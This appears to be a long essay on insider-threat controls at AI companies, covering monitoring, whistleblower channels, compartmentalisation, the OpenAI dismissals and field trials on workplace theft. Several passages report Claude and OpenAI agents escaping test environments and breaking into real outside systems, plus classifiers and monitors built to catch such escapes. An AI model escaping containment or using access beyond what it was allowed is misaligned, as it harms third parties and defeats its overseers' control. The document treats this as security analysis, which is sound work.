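Protecting spoken conversations takes other measures. Cameras can record who enters a room, and sweeps can find hidden devices. Anthropic planned regular sweeps with specialist equipment, extra ones for particular events or threats, searches for intruders, and exercises in which testers try to break in. Sweeps mainly limit how long a device stays in place. If someone plants a recorder at a random time and a weekly sweep reliably finds it, it will have been there for three and a half days on average and seven at most. Staff at OpenAI found the recorder there after about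 two days. Employees can easily see why a camera covers the door of a room where executives discuss unpublished research, but they will find a camera over every desk much harder to accept.

### Colleagues and departures

Colleagues notice signs that logs don't record, such as a new interest in another team's work or an explanation that keeps changing. Anthropic's 2024 plans therefore included teaching employees about insider risk and giving them incentives to report it. A company should reward employees for raising reasonable concerns, even if they turn out to be wrong. If it rewards only concerns that are confirmed, employees will report few ambiguous cases, and some will exaggerate.

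People also have to believe that a report will lead to action and won't harm them. Most employees in MITRE's experiment did not report a fake recruiter, even though they had no friend to protect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, addresses both concerns. Staff can report anonymously and choose who receives the report. At least one of the recipients is an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy, and a board member can receive reports about that officer. The company promises a prompt investigation, quarterly updates to the board and protection from retaliation.

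Those rules cover reports that Anthropic has broken its own policy, but most of their design would also suit suspicions about a colleague. Since early 2026, Anthropic staff have also been able to make an informal inquiry about a possible violation. This seems especially suitable because someone who is uneasy about a friend's behaviour is more likely to ask a question than to make an accusation. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, so an urgent threat need not wait behind routine complaints. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024.

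Outsiders also need a way to report misconduct. The Next Web reported that an outside tip alerted Anthropic to its contractors' misuse of a credential.

When an employee leaves, the company can also review what they accessed in recent weeks, which devices they still have and which permissions remain open. If xAI's account of Xuechen Li is right, a review on the day he resigned might have found the copying two weeks earlier than the company did. Exit reviews should apply to everybody, including executives and popular colleagues, so that being reviewed doesn't amount to an accusation. New staff should hear about the reviews in their first week, so that anyone later tempted to take files to a new job knows the company will check the period when they would do it.

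### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic wants to combine much of this in one system. By 1 January 2027, it aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development work. AI would analyse the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems as well as people. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the AI would also check for training data or processes that conflict with the public document describing how the company's models should behave, which could indicate tampering with a model's values. Anthropic expects to reach this state by the time its models can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

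AI makes it practical to review most of what a company's researchers and agents do, which the company couldn't hire enough people to read. A model can, for example, compare the reason someone gave for opening a file with the work they then did, which a simple count of megabytes can't do. If the model interprets the context correctly, it should also raise fewer false alarms about honest people. However, the published tests of Anthropic's monitor used simulated or edited records of AI agents, so they don't show how well it would work on human staff.

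This goal is one of Anthropic's roadmap targets, which the company describes as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will grade itself. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the whole policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". When Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October 2026, it reported on several other goals but kept this one without reporting any progress. By the end of August, it had taken some steps in the same direction by extending its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents and making unexpected behaviour on its servers easier to see.

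Other companies use at least some of the same methods. For example, xAI reviews logs, and OpenAI used its own models to investigate the recorder.

### When detection comes too late

Noticing a theft does not undo it once a copy has left the company. One of Anthropic's own failures, which involved AI agents instead of employees, shows how long records can go unread. In three incidents, Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in an outside firm's test environment. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, found the problem and stopped all such tests the same day. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the review began only two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and argues that nothing in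 Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic responded by building a real-time classifier. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could likewise pause an employee's unexpected transfer of weights and then investigate. Each false alarm would hold up an honest engineer, so automatic pauses are best kept for actions that are rare and irreversible.

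A model's weights are large files, so limits on outbound data slow their theft and give staff time to respond to an alert. A short description of a training method, however, will be gone before anyone reads the alert. Monitoring can then only help the company identify who took it, though that may still deter others.

### Who watches the monitors

Monitoring staff can see what everyone else is doing, and a central archive of a company's critical work would be worth stealing. The company should therefore restrict access to the archive as tightly as access to the model weights, log investigators' searches, and require two people to approve any deletion or any change to the alerts.

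Senior staff are harder to control because they can order changes. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, every frontier developer have controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on internal use of models. It says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The recommendation is sensible, but an executive who can dismiss the head of security can probably weaken most internal checks, so some of the checking has to come from outside the company.

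AI companies have had a little outside review. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, nonpublic evidence so that it could review the company's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). That review covered a model's conduct and does not imply a comparable check on human insiders. Anthropic also plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but not of how well they work. It recently promised to go further by embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. That access will make the evaluators insiders too, so the company will also have to log what they open.

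## How can leaks of knowledge be reduced without silencing whistleblowers?

Evaluators and departing researchers can memorize much of what they learn at an AI company and share it elsewhere without leaving a record in any log. A training method may fit in one sentence, so limits on how much data can leave the network, which slow the theft of model weights, do almost nothing to stop the method from leaking.

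Leaked knowledge is also hard to recognise afterwards. A stolen copy of the weights matches the original exactly, but a rival that starts using a similar training method may have learned it from a former employee, built on a published paper or had the same idea independently. Even a partial leak can be valuable, because just knowing that an approach works can save a competitor months of trying ones that don't.

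Secrecy about methods can also suppress warnings, because someone warning about a risky training method may have to describe it. A company can restrict access to a model's weights without silencing anyone, since nobody needs to hand over the weights to tell a regulator that the model is dangerous.

### Telling fewer people

Compartmentalisation means dividing up knowledge so that each person learns only what their work requires. OpenAI reportedly does this through "tenting", which limits information about a project to people cleared for it. SiliconANGLE, relaying a Financial Times report from July 2025, described barriers between teams that applied to code, data and even conversations. Staff working on o1, a model OpenAI developed in 2024, could discuss it only with colleagues who were also cleared, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The early version was crude, and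 one person said that "you either had everything or nothing". Managers later began clearing people for just the parts they needed.

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for several clearance levels, with permissions set by role. The plans covered training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of data.

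A simple model shows what a tent can achieve. If *n* people know a method, and each has an independent chance *q* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person who knows a method has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 39% when 500 people know the method and 3% when 30 do. Limiting knowledge to the smaller group also helps after a leak, because investigators have only 30 people to question and the other 470 are not under suspicion.

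A tent protects secrets much less well when people change jobs. If 15% of staff leave each year, a 30-person tent loses four or five people a year, and the chance that nobody leaves is under 1%. California, where several leading AI companies are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A court can order examiners to delete xAI's files from an engineer's devices, but he will still remember what he learned. So a rival may be able to learn things from new hires that it could not have stolen.

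Compartmentalisation still limits how much each leaver can take. Someone who worked on one project can't describe the others, and people remember a general idea better than hundreds of settings and failed experiments. The secrecy is temporary, though, and may not last long. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released the first public version of o1. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which compartmentalisation does nothing to prevent.

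Tenting also depends on computer systems that limit access. Forbidding two engineers to discuss a project achieves little if both can search its code in a shared repository, a weakness that Reuters' sources alleged at OpenAI.

A more awkward problem is that a tent keeps out potential objectors as well as potential leakers. A safety researcher can't question a method she has never heard of. If only 30 people know about it and all of them want the project to succeed, the company may have excluded everyone likely to raise the alarm. Each tent should therefore include someone whose job is to look for dangers and who does not report to the project's leader.

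### Taking away excuses

People with access to sensitive knowledge still need a reason not to share it. Some will be what Cornish and Clarke call "predatory" offenders, and reminders not to talk won't deter them. But many leaks of knowledge look more like the work of "mundane" offenders, who need an excuse to leak.

The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described such justifications in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957). They argued that young offenders largely accepted ordinary morality, and broke the rules by first persuading themselves that the rules did not apply this time. Most sociologists at the time thought instead that delinquents belonged to a subculture with its own values. The table applies Sykes and Matza's five techniques to a possible leaker at an AI company.

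| Technique | What the leaker might think | Measure that weakens the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody told me this was secret" | A label on the document |
| Denial of injury | "Everyone in the field knows this already" | A quick way to check what the company has made public |
| Denial of the victim | "They took the credit for my work" | A fair record of who contributed what |
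| Condemning the condemners | "The executives brief journalists all the time" | The same rules for executives |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "People need to know about this" | A trustworthy channel for safety concerns |

The last thought may also be true. Neutralisation theory explains how people feel able to break a rule, but not whether they were right to break it. A company that treats every appeal to the public interest as an excuse will treat whistleblowers as thieves.

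Rules remove excuses best when they cover the situations that staff actually face. A researcher told only to "protect confidential information" has to guess whether she may mention a negative result at a conference. A useful rule would cover conferences, job interviews, old notes and conversations with outside evaluators, and name somebody who can answer a question the same day. Companies also need to use confidentiality labels sparingly. If a company marks everything confidential, staff can't tell from the label what is sensitive, and can reasonably ignore it.

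Software can remind employees of the rules just before they share something. When someone attaches a labelled file to an outside email, for example, it can show the label and ask them to confirm the recipient. An exit interview can remind leavers that the rules also cover what they remember. The interviewer can ask what the leaver will be working on next, and explain clearly both which methods remain secret and what the leaver is free to use, including general skill. The interviewer should also say that nothing in the contract prevents the leaver from reporting to the authorities. Evidence on whether such interviews prevent leaks is scarce, but they cost little, and an employee who has had one can't easily claim later that nobody explained the rules.

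### Do reminders make people more honest?

Much of the enthusiasm for reminders came from experiments that have since failed to replicate. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, 2008) describes one of the best known. Students wrote down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten. Some could exaggerate their scores for money. Among these, students who had recalled the commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer grids on average than those who had recalled books.

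In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication in which 25 laboratories followed the same protocol. The main analysis covered 4,674 participants from 19 of those laboratories. Among participants who could cheat, those who had recalled the Ten Commandments reported solving 0.11 *more* grids than those who had recalled books, a difference small enough to be chance.

The other famous result came in 2012, when Lisa Shu and four colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and data from a car insurer, whose customers apparently admitted to driving about 10% more miles when they signed first. The finding matters here because a signature on a customs declaration is a standard example of removing excuses, and because government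 agencies adopted signing first.

The same five researchers and two others tried to repeat the result in 2020. They found no effect of signing first in five related experiments with 4,559 people, or in a direct replication with 1,235. They also published the insurer's data. In 2021 three academics who run the blog Data Colada showed that these data looked fabricated. About as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The journal retracted the original paper that September.

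These failures are evidence against subtle moral cues, but they don't show that every promise is useless. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in an online tax game with real money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Results varied with the wording, so a company can't assume that its own pledge works. A game for small sums is also weak evidence of how a researcher with a lucrative offer from a rival would behave.

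Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance (2010) gave employees short stories about somebody breaking a company's computer security policy and asked whether they would do the same. Employees who accepted excuses for breaking the policy were much more likely to say yes. Once the researchers took these excuses into account, fear of sanctions no longer predicted the answers. In a later field experiment with Petri Puhakainen, they trained people to question their excuses for choosing weak passwords. The training made people less accepting of these excuses and strengthened their intention to follow the policy.

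This is a decent reason to address excuses directly in training, but not to give up monitoring. The first study measured excuses and intentions in the same questionnaire, so people who already meant to break the rule may have agreed with whatever excused it. People may also not act on their stated intentions, and choosing a weak password is very different from describing an unreleased method to a competitor.

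Labels and email prompts give people information they may not have known or had forgotten, and create a record that they saw it. These effects do not depend on any of this moral psychology. Companies should use the measures for these effects and not expect them to improve anybody's character.

### Grievances over pay, credit and safety

People who feel cheated find excuses for wrongdoing more easily. Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied an American manufacturer that temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. Theft rose at both compared with a third plant where pay stayed the same, but it rose much less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and showed regret. The study covered only three plants, so other differences between them could explain part of the result, but it suggests that employees react to how a company treats them as well as to the money.

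AI researchers may also resent secrecy because it denies them public credit. A university researcher who has a good idea publishes it under her own name, but if a company keeps her idea secret, outsiders may never learn that it was hers, and she may see a colleague announce the product built on it. The company can keep a fair internal record of contributions, reward people for work they can't publish, and set a date for reconsidering whether the work still needs to be secret. It can also have someone outside the team handle disputes over credit or computing resources. The ByteDance intern's alleged sabotage reportedly began with a dispute over computing resources.

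Disagreements about safety need a different response, because the employee may be right and a fair hearing will not satisfy someone who sees no change. In a letter of 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says the lawmakers relied on The New York Times for their account of the exchange. If that account is right, the employees raised the problem internally, as a company would want. Colleagues who hear such a story may decide to go to a journalist first.

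### Where leaking ends and legitimate disclosure begins

American law offers a starting point because the recipient and purpose of a disclosure matter as much as its content. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would not cover someone who sent the same document to a competitor.

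The amount of detail in a disclosure should matter too. An engineer can tell a regulator that the company's next model hides its reasoning, and describe the tests that revealed this, without supplying the model's design. A disclosure that includes the full design when a description of the danger would be enough looks more like a leak.

But the immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates this with an open letter signed in June 2024 by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks that no law yet covered. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have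 failed, and accepted that such people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

#### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the company backed down after press coverage. It released former employees from these terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

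Confidentiality agreements already forbid staff to reveal secrets such as training methods. Adding a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism even when it relies entirely on public information, does not protect those secrets any further. It may even make leaks more likely, because it gives honest staff a grievance and makes any silence look paid for. Companies can therefore drop such terms without weakening their security. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

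#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI whistleblowers. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

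The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden matters because an employer can nearly always offer another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation.

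Critics object mainly that the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly concerns illegal conduct. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The restriction is difficult to justify on security grounds, because an employee in any job is unlikely to pass secrets to a competitor through an attorney general's office.

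#### Anthropic's reporting policy

A company can offer more than the law requires. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adding reporting channels and the option of an informal inquiry. It published the new version on 24 March. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, had reviewed what appears to be an earlier version and pointed out that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies, which it had not published at the time. AIWI also thought outside research partners and evaluators could probably use the channel, which is sensible because they may see problems that employees have stopped noticing.

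If a reporting channel covers only violations of a policy the company wrote itself, an employee who thinks the policy permits something dangerous has no violation to report.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testing groups are hard to fit into any of these rules because they are neither regulators nor competitors, and they may need to know how a model works to judge whether it is safe. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees in a dispute that was partly about contact with such groups.

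That July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR, the independent evaluator, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. News that all three had been dismissed broke on 1 October. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (2026) relays a Bloomberg source's allegation that they gave company information to an outside testing group, including details of how OpenAI's systems are built.

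OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement to which ABC News refers, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). But it has not disclosed its specific reasons, according to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

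The three gave their account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story about a supposed new model design to the press, and say they never knowingly exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him only verbally that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable. He says that board members and executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

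Wang's case is different. She says that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. If that is right, the main failure was that her access didn't expire when it should have. Dismissing someone who promptly reports a mistake also discourages others from reporting theirs.

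According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the employees' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages are an ordinary privacy precaution, but they also delete evidence that could show whether the sender did anything wrong. The House Democrats called the three employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what the employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

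The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI may hold proof that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, and the three have an obvious interest in having their version believed. The most important disagreement is whether clear rules existed when they acted. OpenAI could answer much of that question by publishing the rules and their dates, with the secrets removed. Vague rules harm both sides, because a real leaker can use them as an excuse and an employer can use them as a pretext for punishing someone.

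SB 53 may offer the three little help even if their account is accurate, because outside testing groups are not among the recipients it names. Companies therefore have to set their own rules for contact with these groups. They could name one person who decides what evaluators may see and answers requests within a day, and keep all discussions in a channel that saves messages. Those records would help expose employees who shared too much and protect those who were only doing their jobs. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI has said it agrees with their recommendations.

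## Does reducing opportunity lower wrongdoing by employees?

Controls that sound sensible, such as clear rules and good records, still need testing. One study found that asking people to sign a form at the top reduced misconduct, but the finding did not hold up when researchers repeated the test. The best test is to introduce a control in some randomly chosen places and not in others, then count the wrongdoing in both. Without random choice, managers tend to put the strictest controls where problems are already worst, which can make a good control look useless. Researchers have run few such experiments on employees, and the best were well outside the technology industry. Comparisons without random assignment are less reliable than these experiments, followed by individual cases, then surveys and expert opinion.

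### Audits of Indonesian road projects

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that a central government agency was certain to audit the project. In the other 325, the chance of such an audit stayed at its usual level of about 4%.

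Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After the villages finished building, engineers dug samples out of each road to estimate the materials in it, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. He also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel is lost when nobody steals any. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

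About 27.7% of the money was missing in villages with the usual odds of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing money overall by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%. In one version of his analysis, the fall for the roads alone was under five points and could be due to chance. Audits that came only after construction worked about as well as those that also took place during it, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

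Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were missing paperwork or skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose from a public report, and Olken estimates that audits cut the missing share in their villages to about 6%.

The auditors did not check who got the construction jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. The average household had a 30% chance. Officials may have been replacing theft with favours to their families. Or they may have wanted workers they could trust, but Olken found no similar rise among other well-connected villagers, which slightly favours the first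 explanation.

He also tested oversight by neighbours. Invitations raised attendance at village meetings by about 40% but had little effect on the total amount missing. Anonymous comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, bypassing the village government. This modestly supports reporting channels that avoid the managers concerned, like the one Anthropic offers. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about AI companies is that a village road committee is not much like a research laboratory.

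### Call centres and hospital records

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied an American telephone fundraising company with 16 call centres. Employees earned more when they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. The company phoned a sample of the supposed donors to check. The researchers varied how much of this checking employees could see, which changed the apparent risk of getting caught. Employees did not know about the experiment.

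When checking seemed to become rarer, a significant share of employees reported more false pledges, but a substantial share did not change their behaviour at all. Employees who felt the company treated them badly were more inclined to take advantage. The result supports both reducing opportunity and relying on loyalty, because monitoring restrained some people and others apparently did not need it. However, it comes from one company, and inventing a pledge is a small offence.

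The closest trial to insider misuse of data took place at a large American academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 medical staff whom a monitoring system had flagged for opening a patient's records without permission. The hospital randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email that night saying that it had identified the access and that opening records without authorisation violates privacy. The other 225 received no email. During the seven-month trial, 4 of those warned (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

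Of the 326 repeat offences in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first one. Many of these employees were probably checking on someone they knew, which makes them more like Cornish and Clarke's "mundane" offenders than like thieves who steal records to sell. The warning email both reminded recipients of the rule and revealed that they were being watched, and the trial can't separate these effects. It also can't show whether monitoring prevents first offences, because everyone in it had already committed one.

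Another reason for caution is that one of the three researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The article calls the trial nonrandomised but describes random selection, and its methods section mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different paper. The gap between 2% and 40% is too large for careless editing to explain, but an independent repeat of the trial would be valuable.

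### Theft monitoring in 392 restaurants

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants, belonging to five chains, that installed software to detect theft by serving staff. The software looked for suspicious changes to bills and sent managers a weekly report naming the employees responsible. Installation was not randomly assigned, but the supplier's schedule largely determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting.

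The supplier also ran the software on records from before installation. This let the researchers see earlier thefts that managers had not known about, and measure both periods in the same way. In a 2013 draft, Pierce and colleagues report that detected theft fell by about $23 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The drop seemed to grow over the first three months, so it was probably not just a brief reaction to the new software.

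Most of the fall came from the same people changing their behavior. Managers told the researchers they were reluctant to fire and replace so many trained staff, and many seem to have just told employees that the software was there. Employees with earlier detected thefts were more likely than others to leave after installation, but they were no more likely to leave in the two weeks after a report, so they probably left by choice.

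Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, which is more than 120 times the fall in detected theft. The researchers think that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, and tips did rise slightly as a share of the bill. The software may also have stopped much more theft than it could detect, or given managers more time to run the restaurant. At the same time, the supplier began sending managers productivity rankings of their servers. Bartenders weren't ranked but also sold more, so the rankings probably don't explain the whole increase. Salaried AI researchers don't earn tips, so a company shouldn't expect its security controls to pay for themselves in this way.

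The study has two main weaknesses. The installation dates were not truly random, and the software detected only six kinds of theft, so staff could have switched to taking stock without the researchers noticing. The draft concluded that misconduct was "primarily a result of managerial policies rather than individual differences in ethics or morality". The published article says, more cautiously, that misconduct is "not solely" a matter of individual ethics and that management can influence it too. The evidence supports this milder claim, since the researchers changed the monitoring but did not measure anybody's morals.

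### Later trials and systematic reviews

Later experiments have mostly measured outcomes other than theft. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, put tracking devices in Kenyan minibuses (255, according to an earlier draft) and randomly chose which owners could see the data. Those owners changed their drivers' contracts, and the drivers worked harder and took fewer risks. The experiment shows that monitoring can change how people work, but provides little evidence on whether it would stop them stealing.

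Pay can also create a reason for misconduct. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (2016), Flory, Leibbrandt and List examined more than 6,500 calls by over 80 call-centre workers on different contracts. Workers paid by their rank against one another were more productive than those on a fixed wage, but they also cheated and sabotaged their colleagues considerably more. This is evidence for reducing provocation, which security advice often neglects. An AI company that makes researchers compete for bonuses or computing time may be encouraging the sort of sabotage that ByteDance alleges against its intern.

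*Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 randomised experiments on corruption among public officials. Measures based on control and deterrence reduced corruption, while the effect of organisational and cultural reforms was not statistically significant. Combinations of measures worked better than single ones. All of these measures worked better against embezzlement than against bribery, and embezzlement is closer to what an insider does.

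This appears to favour reducing opportunity over building loyalty, but 25 of the 29 experiments took place in laboratories, where participants play a game for about an hour. A larger fine can work in that time, whereas changing an organisation's culture may take years. Mugellini and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their result. Their review also excludes corruption between private parties, such as an employee selling one company's secrets to another.

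In the bribery experiments, a high chance of detection had no effect when the fines were low, which complicates the general rule that the chance of getting caught matters more than the penalty. A company that notices every breach but does nothing about them may therefore deter very little. The hospital's warnings worked even though nobody was punished during the trial, but the staff who received them could reasonably expect punishment if they carried on.

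Good studies are scarce in this field. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Corruption Policy*, an earlier review of measures in developing countries, screened nearly 6,300 papers and found only 14 that met its standards. Good studies of technical controls are even scarcer. No published field trial appears to have measured whether egress limits, two-party approval or data-loss-prevention software (which looks for confidential material leaving a network) reduces theft by insiders.

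### What Barings can and can't show

Where there are no trials, security advice often relies on famous disasters. Barings, a British merchant bank, sent Nick Leeson to Singapore in 1992, where he came to run both its futures trading and the settlement office, which confirms trades and reconciles the accounts. Most banks give these jobs to different people, a practice called separation of duties, so that whoever makes a loss can't also control the record of it. Leeson hid his losing trades in an account meant for correcting errors. The hidden losses grew from £23 million at the end of 1993 to £208 million a year later and £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995. The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he give up settlement, but he kept it.

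The case clearly shows the purpose of separating duties. An AI company has the same reason to stop an engineer who can export model weights from also managing the logs that record exports. But the case does not show how much difference the control makes. Nobody has counted the firms that combined trading and settlement without coming to harm, and nobody can know what would have happened in 1994 with a separate settlement manager. Leeson's superiors in London sent enormous sums to Singapore without finding out what they were for, so they might have ignored a settlement manager's warnings too.

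Société Générale, a French bank, did separate trading from settlement, yet it lost €4.9 billion in 2008 on positions that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had concealed. He had previously worked in an office that processed and checked trades, and he knew its routines. Someone could therefore cite Leeson to argue that separation of duties is essential, or Kerviel to argue that it is overrated.

### Why surveys of employees are weak evidence

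Surveys avoid the problem of small numbers, and several have tested situational crime prevention directly. In *Motivation and opportunity based model to reduce information security insider threats*, Safa, Maple and colleagues (2018) analysed usable questionnaires from 518 employees of South African e-commerce, banking and insurance companies. They concluded that raising the effort and risk of misbehaviour, reducing its rewards and removing excuses for it all improved employees' attitudes to security, and that better attitudes led to less misbehaviour. They found no significant effect from reducing provocation.

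The survey asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Reducing anonymity influence my attitude to avoid misbehaviour in organisation", rather than comparing workplaces that had these controls with workplaces that lacked them. The answers are opinions about what affects the respondents, and people are often wrong about this. The measure of "actual misbehaviour" was also a set of opinions, including "I never jeopardize information security with my behaviour". An employee who steals would have a strong reason to agree with that, especially on a form handed out at work.

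Using one questionnaire for everything also makes the scores appear related, because people who like to agree, or who want to look responsible, will give high scores to the controls, their own attitudes and their own conduct. The average answer to almost every question was about 4 out of 5. One statement, that misbehaviour was "unacceptable for me", appeared under both personal norms and attitude, though the researchers later dropped it from personal norms.

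The simple correlations in the same article are weaker than its conclusions suggest. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, answers about raising effort had a correlation of only 0.10 with answers about conduct. Reducing provocation, which the researchers rejected on the basis of their model, had the highest correlation of the five strategies, at 0.33. The strongest influence on attitudes in the model was commitment to the organisation's policies, which belongs to the loyalty approach. So even if the survey is reliable, it doesn't show that reducing opportunity works better than relying on loyalty.

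Expert judgement is the best evidence available for most of the controls that RAND recommends for protecting model weights. Experts understand how an attack would work and can often say with confidence that a control would block a particular step. But an expert who overrates a control may never find out, because the theft it failed to prevent may go unnoticed.

### How far the results carry over to AI companies

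The experiments could measure an effect because the offences were common. In the restaurant study, the software flagged some theft in about 13% of the weeks that individual servers worked. Attempts to steal model weights are presumably far rarer, so a similar trial would be nearly impossible.

Let *p*₁ be the rate of an offence without a control and *p*₂ the rate with it. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one), the number of observations needed in each group is about

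*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The table shows what this means for a control that halves the rate. The second and fourth rates are assumptions.

| Outcome | Rate without the control | Observations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital employee opens records again after a first offence | 40% | 80 people |
| An approver accepts an improper test request | 20% | 200 requests |
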